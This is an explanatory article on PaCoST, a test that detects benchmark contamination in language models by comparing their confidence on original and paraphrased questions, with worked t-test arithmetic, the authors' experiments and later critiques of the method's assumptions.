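# PaCoST: Detecting Benchmark Contamination by Comparing a Model's Confidence on Original and Paraphrased Questions

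## Benchmark contamination and how PaCoST tests for it

PaCoST (Paired Confidence Significance Testing) is a statistical test for benchmark contamination in large language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, and developers quote the share of questions a model gets right as a measure of its ability. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the data the model learned from. Zhang, Lin and Wan of Peking University published the test in November 2024 in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. It compares a model's confidence on the original questions with its confidence on paraphrases of them. If the model is reliably more confident on the originals, they take this as evidence that it trained on the benchmark.

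### Why outsiders have to infer contamination

A benchmark score is useful because it helps predict how well a model will answer similar questions it hasn't seen. Exposure, meaning that the model saw a benchmark item in training, makes this prediction less reliable. The model may have recalled the answer instead of working it out, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. OpenAI reported a strong result for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and claimed that there was no contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2024) describes a later check in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems in a sample from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones.

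Contamination also affects newer models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training data.

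Proving that a benchmark leaked into a model's training data doesn't show how much the leak raised the model's score, and the evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. *The Contamination Paradox* reports that benchmark scores rise with model size and with the number of copies of the benchmark in the training data, but that leaked questions have little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of data for their size, as many frontier systems are. OpenAI nonetheless found signs that exposure helped frontier models on SWE-bench Verified.

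The direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders can rarely do that. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the practices behind 30 models and found adequate information about the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these and published overlap statistics for the other five. A year later, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies and found that none adequately reported this overlap, not even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall.

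Benchmark questions can leak into training data without any bad intent. Crawlers collect them from public sites such as GitHub, and researchers who test a model through its developer's servers send the developer the questions. Developers may not know what is in their own training data, and outsiders can usually judge contamination only from the model's behaviour.

### Two ways to train on a test question

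Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark as a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a question and y is its correct answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token, and training adjusts the model so that the text in the training data becomes more probable. Training does this by lowering the negative logarithm of that probability, which is zero when the model gives the text a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls.

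In question-and-answer contamination the model learns to predict the whole item, question included. Training then minimises

−log P(x, y) = −log P(y | x) − log P(x)

where P(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the question. In answer-only contamination the question serves merely as context, and training minimises −log P(y | x) alone.

Question-and-answer contamination tends to arise in pretraining, when a crawler picks up a web page of questions and answers and the model is trained on all of its text alike. Answer-only contamination is typical of supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers commonly train the model to produce only the response to a prompt, not the prompt itself.

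The distinction between question-and-answer and answer-only contamination matters for detection because answer-only contamination involves so little text. If a sixty-word multiple-choice question has the answer "B", question-and-answer contamination trains the model on all sixty words and the letter, while answer-only contamination trains it only on the letter. Detectors that check whether the model can recite the question, or whether it assigns the wording a suspiciously high probability, then have little evidence to use. PaCoST is meant to detect both kinds.

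Because −log P(y | x) appears in both objectives, *PaCoST* defines contamination as training that reduces this term, making the correct answer more probable given the question. This is narrower than the everyday sense, since it excludes a model that saw the questions without the answers. The definition also depends on training and not on scores, whereas *ConStat*, another detection method, defines contamination as inflated performance that does not generalise.

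### Paraphrases and P(True)

To tell whether a model's confidence on a benchmark is unusually high, PaCoST compares it with the model's confidence on paraphrased questions. New questions of exactly the same difficulty would be ideal, but they are hard to write, and any difference in difficulty would show up as a difference in confidence. A second model, Llama-2-Chat-7B (a small chat model from Meta), rewords each question x into a paraphrase x′, with instructions to keep the meaning, drop no information and leave all numbers alone. The answer key stays unchanged because a faithful paraphrase has the same correct answer. PaCoST uses the same paraphrasing model for every model it tests.

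The model under test, M, now answers both versions. In a further prompt the authors show M the question along with the answer it has just given, and ask whether that answer is correct, Yes or No. They ignore which word M would print and read off the probability it assigns to "Yes". For the original question this is

c = P(Yes | x, M(x), M)

where M(x) is the model's own answer, and for the paraphrase it is c′ = P(Yes | x′, M(x′), M). In the paper's illustration, a model picks option B on a multiple-choice question and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92, so its confidence is 0.92. The confidence gap for an item is c − c′.

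This measure of confidence, known as P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic in which models labelled their own proposed answers true or false. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. However, models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) also typically stayed near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated, meaning that it did not match how often the answers were right. A few examples helped a good deal, and PaCoST's prompt includes some.

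Later work casts doubt on the idea that models "know what they know". In the experiments of *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two large models learned to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did. This suggests that P(True) is mostly a model's judgement of how well an answer fits a question, and draws on little special knowledge of its own correctness. PaCoST can still work if that is true. It doesn't need P(True) to be well calibrated either, since a constant bias cancels when one confidence is subtracted from the other. But it does need P(True) to rise when the model has trained on a particular wording, and otherwise to stay the same when the wording changes.

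Zhang and colleagues reject a simpler measure of confidence, the probability the model gives to its answer in the first place, because they say such probabilities are unnaturally high. They cite Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, but the citation fits badly. The overconfidence reported in that paper concerns confidence that models state in words, and in its comparison on GPT-3, measures built from token probabilities were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PaCoST itself provides better evidence. After fine-tuning on benchmark answers, a Llama model gave its chosen option a probability of around 0.99999 whether the option was right or wrong, which leaves hardly any room for a gap between original and paraphrase. P(True) is also a token probability, of the word "Yes", so it could in principle get just as close to 1, though the 0.92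 in the illustration is at least somewhat lower.

Confidence stated in words has a different defect, which is that it is too coarse. When asked for a percentage, the models that Xiong and colleagues studied mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%. A shift from 0.91 to 0.93 disappears on that scale, so a test that averages small differences would be averaging mostly zeros. Stated confidence may also be inaccurate, but the evidence is less clear and the problem is less serious for PaCoST. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites conflicting results on whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites findings that stated confidence is too high and that no single prompting strategy corrects it across models and datasets.

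PaCoST measures how confident a model is in its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The paper also tests a "simplified" variant that skips the answering step and shows the model the correct answer from the key, so that confidence becomes P(Yes | x, y, M). This saves two calls per item. The paper argues against the variant because a contaminated model often does just as well on paraphrased questions as on the originals. If it has learned that the answer is B, it will endorse B under either wording, and the confidence gap disappears. In the paper's experiments, the variant missed one of two deliberately contaminated models.

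The full version of PaCoST does not use the answer key. If a model is confident but wrong on the original question, and right but less confident on the paraphrase, it contributes a positive gap, just as it would if both answers were right. M may also give different answers to x and x′, in which case the gap is the difference between its confidence in two different answers. The confidence gap therefore does not directly measure whether exposure raised the model's score, though this is not a mistake in the method.

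### The paired t-test

Each item now has one confidence gap, dᵢ = cᵢ − cᵢ′. Individual gaps are noisy, so the question is whether their average lies further above zero than chance would explain. Write μ for the mean gap the model would show over an unlimited supply of such items. The null hypothesis is that μ ≤ 0, and the alternative is that μ > 0. A paired t-test decides between them using three quantities, the mean m of the n gaps, their standard deviation s, and the ratio t:

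m = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

s = √[ Σ(dᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) ]

t = m / (s / √n)

The denominator s / √n is the standard error, roughly how much the mean of n gaps would vary from sample to sample. A t of 2 therefore means that the observed mean is two standard errors above zero. The p-value, calculated from t and n, is the probability of a t at least this large if μ were exactly zero. If p is below 0.05, PaCoST classifies the model as contaminated on that benchmark. The test is one-sided, so only higher confidence on the originals can lead to this result. A model that is clearly more confident on the paraphrases gets a p close to 1.

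An invented example with five items shows the arithmetic.

| Item | P(True), original | P(True), paraphrase | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.20, so the mean is 0.04. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0126; dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.056. The standard error is 0.056 / √5, or about 0.025, and t is about 1.59. With five items, p is about 0.09, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis, even though four of the five gaps are positive.

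Pairing matters here because the model's confidence varies far more between questions (from 0.55 to 0.92 on the originals) than between two wordings of the same question. Subtracting within each pair removes the variation that comes from some questions being easier than others. Comparing the two columns as separate groups would lower t to about 0.4.

Sample size affects the p-value even more. If the mean stays at 0.04 and the standard deviation at 0.056, but there are 100 items, t is about 7.1 and p is far below one in a million. Eight items would be enough to get p under 0.05. A large sample also makes tiny gaps significant. With 400 items and the same standard deviation, a mean gap of half a percentage point would give p under 0.05. The p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data, so it doesn't measure how contaminated a model is.

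Testing more items also takes more model calls, which Zhang and colleagues list among the method's limitations. Each item takes five calls: one to write the paraphrase, two to answer the two versions, and two to measure the confidence. Testing 400 items therefore takes 2,000 calls. Anyone testing many models on the same benchmark can reuse the paraphrases, which leaves four calls per item for each model after the first.

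### What the p-value means and what the inference assumes

The paper describes p as "the probability of mis-rejecting the null hypothesis", which is a common mistake. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true. In the example, a p of 0.09 means that if the true mean gap were zero, samples of five items would produce a t of 1.59 or more about 9% of the time. It does not mean that someone who rejected the null hypothesis would have a 9% chance of being wrong. That chance also depends on how common contamination is among the models tested and how often the test catches it, and the formula for p includes neither. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* describes a closely related mistake, in which researchers treat p as the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the data.

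PaCoST limits wrong rejections by fixing its significance threshold at 0.05 in advance. As *Null hypothesis significance testing* explains, the preset level is the maximum probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Someone who ran PaCoST on many benchmarks where the true mean gap was zero would wrongly reject the null hypothesis for about 5% of them, provided the test's statistical assumptions held. One assumption is that the gaps follow a normal distribution, which matters little with hundreds of items. Another is that the items are independent of one another, and a large sample does not correct for dependence between them.

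The paper is also inconsistent about what a p-value of 0.05 or more means. The text correctly says that there is then no statistically significant evidence of contamination. But the algorithm's pseudocode returns "not Contaminated", and failing to reject the null hypothesis cannot support that conclusion.

The t-test assesses only whether the mean gap in confidence between the original and paraphrased questions is above zero. Concluding that the model trained on the benchmark also requires assuming that the mean gap would be zero or less without exposure, and the t-test cannot establish this. The assumption could fail if the benchmark's questions are carefully worded and the paraphrases are a little clumsy. A model that had never seen the benchmark might then be slightly less confident on the paraphrases. Over several hundred items, the test would flag this wording effect, a gap caused by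 the rewording alone, just as readily as contamination.

PaCoST explicitly states a different assumption, that a model tends to be more confident on questions it has trained on. The test relies on this to detect contamination, but the extra confidence must also be specific to the original wording. If training on a question makes the model equally confident on every paraphrase, the gap is zero and the test misses the contamination. Checking either assumption requires models whose training data the experimenters control, because p-values from models with unknown training data can't show whether it holds.

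## The authors' experiments and what they found

### Planting contamination in two models

To test whether PaCoST detects contamination, Zhang and colleagues deliberately contaminated two small chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, by fine-tuning them on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from WMDP. They used another 400 WMDP questions as data the models had not been fine-tuned on. WMDP is a set of 3,668 four-option questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

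WMDP suits the purpose because experts wrote it and it came out after both models, so neither is likely to have trained on it already. Li and colleagues warn that many of the biology questions draw on open-access papers that were probably in models' training data. But those papers would give a model the facts, not the wording of the questions, which is what PaCoST depends on.

The fine-tuning was answer-only, which is the harder kind of contamination to detect, and it had a strong effect. Another detector that the authors ran on the fine-tuned Llama measured little more than whether the model answered correctly. Its results imply that Llama got about 86% of the trained questions right, compared with about 40% of the untrained ones.

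The table gives the p-values for PaCoST and for the simplified variant, which shows the model the correct answer instead of its own.

| Model | Questions | PaCoST | Simplified variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | the 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.94 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | the other 400 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | the 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | the other 400 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
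| Llama, original | the 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Llama, original | the other 400 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, original | the 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Mistral, original | the other 400 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

PaCoST got all eight cases right. The most convincing comparison is between each model before and after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 questions. Before fine-tuning, the models didn't show the gap in confidence between original and paraphrased questions, which they should have if clumsy paraphrases had caused it.

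The comparison with the 400 untrained questions is weaker than it looks, because at least 127 of them must be about cybersecurity or chemistry. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and training on 1,000 biology questions leaves only 273. Fine-tuning on biology questions might make a model more confident about the usual phrasing of WMDP biology questions in general, including ones it never saw, and cybersecurity questions would be a poor test for that effect.

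In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained small models on half of a bank of 120 arithmetic problems and compared their accuracy on original and reworded versions. The models were more accurate on the original wording across the whole bank, including the 60 problems they weren't trained on. PaCoST could have tested for this kind of spread more directly with an untrained set made up only of biology questions, and WMDP had enough of them for a sample of 273.

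The p-values also give a rough estimate of the size of the confidence gaps. For Llama, a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 items corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.3, and dividing by √1,000 gives a mean gap of about 0.17 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.11 for Mistral. These average gaps are small, even though the models had trained directly on the answers.

### Why the simplified variant missed Llama

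Zhang and colleagues attribute the variant's p-value of 0.94 for the fine-tuned Llama to memorised answers that the model still gives when questions are reworded. Opoku and Banahene later confirmed that much of what a model memorises carries over to reworded questions. When they leaked maths problems into the fine-tuning of four models, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen.

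But the explanation doesn't account for the full version's success. When Llama picks the correct option under both wordings, the full version and the simplified variant ask it to judge the same answer, so the confidence gap is the same in both. If both versions also used the same paraphrases, the whole difference between 0.94 and 6 × 10⁻⁸ must come from questions that Llama got wrong in at least one wording. For example, it may have recalled the answer to the original with high confidence, then chosen a different answer to the paraphrase with less confidence. Splitting the gaps by whether each answer was correct would show whether this happened.

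### Stability checks

Zhang and colleagues then varied the sample size. On the trained questions, the fine-tuned models gave these p-values:

| Items | Llama, fine-tuned | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 500 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The p-value stayed above 0.05 at every sample size on the untrained questions, and on both sets of questions for the original models. The authors conclude that the method works properly with 100 to 1,000 items.

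That is somewhat generous for the lower end. If Llama's true gap is 0.17 standard deviations, a new sample of 100 questions would give p below 0.05 only about half the time. If Mistral's is 0.11, it would happen about three times in ten. With 400 questions, the chances rise to roughly 95% and 70%. The Mistral results are also erratic. Its p was far smaller with 500 questions than with 1,000, so the gap in standard deviations must have been about twice as large in the smaller sample.

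The remaining checks used only Llama. Across five random seeds, the fine-tuned model's p-value on the questions it was trained on ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.01. All five results were significant, but the largest p-value was 250,000 times the smallest, even though the model and its contamination were the same. A p-value from a single run is therefore a very poor guide to how heavily a model is contaminated.

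The original Llama's p-value never fell below 0.73 in ten runs with these seeds, five on each set of questions. A p-value above 0.5 means that the average gap was negative, so the model was slightly more confident on the paraphrases every time. Rewording therefore mostly made contamination harder to detect in this experiment. The main experiment gave a p-value of 0.12 for the same model on the same trained questions, which again shows how much the results vary between runs.

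Replacing the paraphrasing model with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 left the conclusions unchanged. The fine-tuned Llama had a p-value of 0.002 on trained questions and 0.23 on untrained ones, and the original Llama had 0.99 on both. This suggests that PaCoST doesn't depend on a quirk of Llama's own rewording, though the evidence comes from only two paraphrasing models of similar size.

The authors also fine-tuned Llama on questions and answers together. The p-value fell to 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the data used for fine-tuning and was 0.75 on data that was not used. One would expect a stronger signal when the model has learned the wording of the question as well as the answer.

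Finally, they checked the paraphrases of 100 questions from the trained set and 100 from the untrained set. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, averaged 0.95 and 0.94. Two human annotators judged that 89% and 91% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning without simply copying the text.

About one paraphrase in ten therefore failed, either by copying the original question or by changing its meaning. A copied question contributes a confidence gap near zero, which makes contamination harder to detect. A question whose meaning has changed may be confusing or have no correct option, which could lower the model's confidence and create a gap even if the model had never seen the benchmark. The approval rates don't show how many failures were of each kind.

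The authors are not releasing the contaminated models because they regard WMDP as dangerous material that models should forget rather than memorise. Anyone who wants to repeat these experiments will have to fine-tune their own models.

### A survey of ten open models

Zhang and colleagues then tested ten open models whose exposure to benchmark data they did not know. The models were Llama-2-Chat in two sizes, Llama-3-Instruct, Mistral-Instruct, Phi-3, Qwen1.5 in two sizes, Qwen2, Yi and DeepSeek. All were small by current standards, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

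The authors ran each model on 400 randomly chosen items from each of six benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and in WinoGrande, it chooses the word that resolves an ambiguous sentence. TruthfulQA tests whether the model gives true answers to questions where misconceptions are common.

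The ten models and six benchmarks make 60 tests. The authors treat each one separately and call a model "suspected contaminated" wherever p is below 0.05. Counting their results by benchmark gives the following:

| Benchmark | Models with p < 0.05 | Models with p < 0.00083 | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6 | 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MMLU | 4 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
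| HellaSwag | 4 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| WinoGrande | 3 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| TruthfulQA | 3 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All six | 24 | 7 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

If the true mean gap had been zero in every test, about three of the 60 p-values would have fallen below 0.05 by chance. In the survey, 24 did, so chance alone is not a plausible explanation for the overall pattern. But chance may well explain a few of the individual flags, and a p-value of 0.03 or 0.04 is not enough to tell whether a particular flag is one of them.

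The second column of counts shows how many results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which the authors do not use. The correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the 60 tests, giving 0.00083, to keep the chance of even one false rejection at 5% or less. Seven results pass, involving five of the ten models, with at least one on every benchmark.

The correction is strict enough that it would discard real cases of contamination. With one of the five seeds, the deliberately contaminated Llama had a p-value of 0.01, which would have failed this threshold. The seven results that pass are the hardest to attribute to chance, and the other 17 are weaker evidence.

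The correction weakens the evidence that ARC-Easy in particular is severely contaminated. The authors single it out because PaCoST flags six models on it, more than on any other benchmark. But only one of the six results remains significant after the correction, and the smallest p-value on ARC-Easy is higher than the smallest on any other benchmark. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two models, one of them a Mistral-7B-Instruct, lost accuracy when ARC questions were reworded. Either contamination or mere sensitivity to phrasing could explain that drop.

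Three models have four flags each, and six have two each. Model X has no flags, and its lowest p-value is 0.17. The authors call it perhaps the "cleanest".

The nonsignificant results are informative too. In 46 of the 60 tests p is below 0.5, meaning the average confidence gap was positive. If the models had not seen the benchmarks and wording had no effect, about half the gaps would be positive. Widespread mild contamination would produce this pattern, but so would paraphrases that are slightly harder to answer than the originals. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) accounts for this by subtracting the gap that a clean model shows on the same items, but the survey has no such baseline. The authors also checked paraphrase quality only on WMDP, not on these benchmarks. HellaSwag's items are unfinished passages, which may be harder to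 reword well.

### Why nobody can check the flags

The authors list the ten models but label the results Model I to Model X, "to avoid potential harmful effects". This protects developers from an accusation that might be wrong, but it also prevents anyone from comparing the flags with what is known about each model's training data.

According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), Meta marked 8.4% of HellaSwag examples and 11% of MMLU examples as contaminated in its own analysis of Llama 2. If the models were named, a reader could check whether PaCoST flags the two Llama-2-Chat models on these benchmarks. PaCoST flags Models I and II on MMLU and HellaSwag only. Identifying them as the Llama 2 pair from this result would assume that PaCoST is accurate, which the comparison was supposed to test.

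By contrast, *ConStat* reports p-values of 0.047 and 0.037 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models on ARC, and no sign of contamination on HellaSwag. If PaCoST had reported its results with names, readers could have seen which account they agree with.

Searching the training data itself would be better still. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) did this for the corpus behind the first Llama models and for the Pile, a public collection of training text, and found substantial contamination with HellaSwag and MMLU in both corpora. Running PaCoST on named models trained on a searchable corpus would test it on contamination that arose naturally, which the WMDP experiment cannot do.

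### What the authors recommend

Zhang and colleagues say they do not accuse any developer of contaminating a model on purpose. They think some contamination may be inevitable because training sets are so large. They also note that a contaminated model is not necessarily a bad one. They consider detection useful because people then know when to look for other evidence of a model's ability.

The authors conclude more broadly that evaluation should stop relying on fixed benchmarks. Public benchmarks soon end up in training data, and outsiders can't judge the quality of private ones or fully trust their results. The authors suggest using dynamic sources instead, such as user feedback or a system in which anyone can build a benchmark and the results are combined, but they don't test these ideas.

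A later paper, *MMBench-Live* (2026), presents a continuously updated set of questions about images and applies PaCoST to both this set and the older, fixed MMBench. The confidence gap was smaller on the live version but statistically significant on both. Either some of the newer material was already in the model's training data, or PaCoST was responding to something other than contamination.

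## What a significant or non-significant result shows

Someone who uses a PaCoST result to argue that a model's score is too high makes four claims:

1. The model's mean confidence gap on the benchmark is above zero.
2. Without exposure, the gap would have been zero or negative.
3. So the model saw the benchmark in training.
4. That exposure raised its score.

The t-test supports only claim 1. Concluding from a non-significant result that a model is uncontaminated also requires assuming that exposure to the benchmark would have produced a confidence gap between the original and paraphrased questions, and that the sample was large enough to detect it. Later experiments give reasons to doubt all of these steps.

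### A significant gap on questions the model had never seen

The clearest warning comes from *MMBench-Live*, which ran PaCoST on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. It used the old MMBench questions and a set of new questions that language models wrote about recently collected images. The last two columns of the table show what a sample of 400 items would typically give, calculated from the reported effect sizes.

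| Questions | Items | Mean gap | Effect size | p | t at 400 items | p at 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | about 4,300 | 0.0118 | 0.097 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| Live version | about 5,900 | 0.0060 | 0.059 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.12 |

The model can't have trained on the new questions, because its technical report appeared in February 2025 and the two models that wrote the questions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, came out later that year. The model may have seen a few of the images, since the authors limited only some of their searches to recent uploads. But the original question and its paraphrase come with the same image, so having seen it before shouldn't make the model more confident on one wording than the other.

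The gap on the live questions is therefore probably due to wording. Contamination could still have contributed indirectly, because the live questions imitate MMBench's, and if Qwen trained on MMBench, it may be more confident about anything phrased in that style. Either way, a p-value of about three in a million did not mean that the model had seen these questions.

The paper's appendix reports another odd result, on three sets of questions whose images had been edited with an earlier method that added objects, removed them or extended the picture. The mean gaps were between 0.038 and 0.042, more than three times the gap on MMBench itself. If these sets derive from MMBench, as seems likely, editing the images can't have made the questions more contaminated. Perhaps the edits made the model less confident in its answers and more sensitive to wording.

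The paper treats the confidence gap as a proxy for contamination and compares its strength on the two benchmarks, without trying to decide whether either is contaminated in absolute terms. It concludes that the live version shows weaker signs of memorisation, but adds that the results are "insufficient on their own to draw strong conclusions about multimodal contamination".

The two mean gaps differ by about 2.5 standard errors, so the difference is probably not noise. But it reflects memorisation only if paraphrasing has the same effect on both sets of questions apart from any memorisation, and it may affect questions written by language models differently.

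### Why an effect size belongs beside the p-value

The effect size in the table is Cohen's d, the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. It is related to the t-statistic by

t = d × √n

where n is the number of items. Unlike t, d doesn't systematically grow with the sample.

The one-sided test needs a t of about 1.65. MMBench would reach that with roughly 290 items and the live questions with roughly 780. Zhang and colleagues used 400 items for each benchmark in their survey, which would be enough only for MMBench. An auditor who tested 400 items would probably have called the live questions clean, while one who tested all 5,900 would have called them contaminated.

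These are typical values, and individual samples would vary. If a clean model has a wording effect of 0.059, a test on 400 items will flag it about a third of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. If every test in the ten-model survey had a wording effect of this size, about 19 of the 60 results would be significant without any contamination, compared with the 24 the survey found. But only one or two results would then fall below the Bonferroni threshold, and the survey had seven, so a uniform wording effect of this size can't explain the most significant results.

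Reporting the mean gap with a confidence interval would make the result much easier to judge. For the live questions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, so the gap is real but tiny. Its size doesn't identify the cause, but unlike a p-value, it can sensibly be compared with the gap in a model known to be uncontaminated.

### How large a wording effect can get

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng made that comparison for accuracy. They reanalysed answers that the *ConStat* researchers had released from 47 public models and 74 deliberately fine-tuned ones. On HellaSwag, Llama-2 base models that they treat as clean scored about 21 percentage points higher on the original items than on the paraphrases, a gap as large as the one in models trained on the test set. They say this happened because HellaSwag's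 wrong endings are designed to mislead, and rewording them made the items harder for every model.

The contamination that Meta found in its own analysis of Llama-2 could explain only part of the 21-point gap. Meta marked 8.4% of HellaSwag as contaminated, so even if the models had answered every one of those items correctly in the original and wrongly in the paraphrase, this would account for only 8.4 points.

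After Xiao and Cheng corrected for the clean model's gap, training on the test set produced an average advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording, compared with −1.2 points for training only on the benchmark's training questions. The method flagged six of the eight models trained on the test set at the default settings and neither of the two controls. Two controls are too few to show that false alarms are rare, but the correction clearly removes a large error.

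The 21-point figure doesn't apply directly to PaCoST, which measures confidence and uses different paraphrases. In the survey, six of the ten models showed no significant gap on HellaSwag, so PaCoST's rewording evidently didn't create a large gap in every model. But the survey's smallest p-value was also on HellaSwag, and rewording may account for part of the gap in that result.

### When too few items leaked

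A non-significant result may mean only that the test had little chance of finding anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, analyse the common case in which only some of a benchmark's items leaked. If a fraction α of the items leaked, the average signal shrinks in proportion. For an 80% chance of detection at the 0.05 level, the number of items needed is roughly

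n = (2.49 / (α × e))²

where e is the average shift that exposure causes in a leaked item, in standard deviations.

Shihab and colleagues did not test PaCoST, but its results can supply a value for e. In the WMDP experiment, the fine-tuned Llama had a mean gap of about 0.17 standard deviations when every item had leaked. If the gap without exposure is zero, the formula gives about 210 items. If only a fifth of the benchmark had leaked, it gives about 5,300. These figures are best read as minimums, because Shihab and colleagues found the formula too optimistic in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. Those settings used much smaller samples, however.

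A wording effect in the opposite direction makes matters worse. When Mistral wrote the paraphrases, the original Llama had a p-value of 0.99 on the 1,000 questions, which implies a mean gap of about −0.07 standard deviations. The fine-tuned Llama's p-value of 0.002 implies about +0.09. If a fifth of the questions had leaked and the rest behaved as in the original model, the average would have been

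0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × (−0.07) ≈ −0.04

The expected gap is negative, so testing more questions would only push the p-value closer to 1. In this example, more than two fifths of the questions would have to leak for the average gap to rise above zero.

### When the advantage carries over to paraphrases

Contamination is also hard to detect if exposure helps the model on the paraphrase almost as much as on the original. Opoku and Banahene measured this in four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They took 200 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, and leaked 100 of them into each model's fine-tuning data. They compared the change in accuracy on the leaked problems with the change on the other 100 to remove the general effects of fine-tuning. They trained each model four times, and the table gives the averages in percentage points.

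| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| All four | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

Comparing accuracy on originals and paraphrases shows only the last column. That comparison missed about 76% of the average gain, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means that the model gained more on the paraphrases than on the leaked wording, as StableLM did. Its accuracy on the leaked problems rose by 18 points, yet the comparison suggested that it was not contaminated.

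The visible difference also says little about how much a model gained. OLMo's gain on the leaked wording was almost four times SmolLM2's, but their visible differences were nearly the same. (OLMo's figure needs some care, because fine-tuning badly damaged its accuracy on the problems that had not leaked. Much of its "gain" was protection from that damage.)

The effect was even stronger on ARC, the school science benchmark. StableLM's accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked wording and by 51 points on paraphrases, a difference of −2 points. The paraphrases reworded only the question and kept the answer options, so the answer text the model had memorised appeared in both versions. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, the gain on paraphrases fell to about 20 points on average over four runs. Rewording the options would therefore have made this leak much easier to detect. PaCoST's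 paraphrasing prompt asks for a reworded question and gives no instructions about the options.

These experiments used small models and deliberate, heavy leaks of benchmark data, and only one model was tested on ARC. They show that a model can keep most of the advantage it gains from a leak when the questions are reworded, but they don't show how much it keeps after ordinary pretraining.

Shihab and colleagues found a similar pattern in how predictable the text was to a small model. Training on exact question-and-answer text shifted this measure by 1.01 standard deviations relative to a clean training run, while training on paraphrases shifted it by 0.70. The two conditions differed in amount of exposure, so the ratio between these shifts is only approximate.

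Paraphrases in the training data can also mislead an auditor. Xiao and Cheng's method flagged none of the models they classify as trained on a paraphrased test set. After correction, those models scored 9.1 points lower on the original wording than on the paraphrases. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions revealed the leak, with a gap of 33.4 points.

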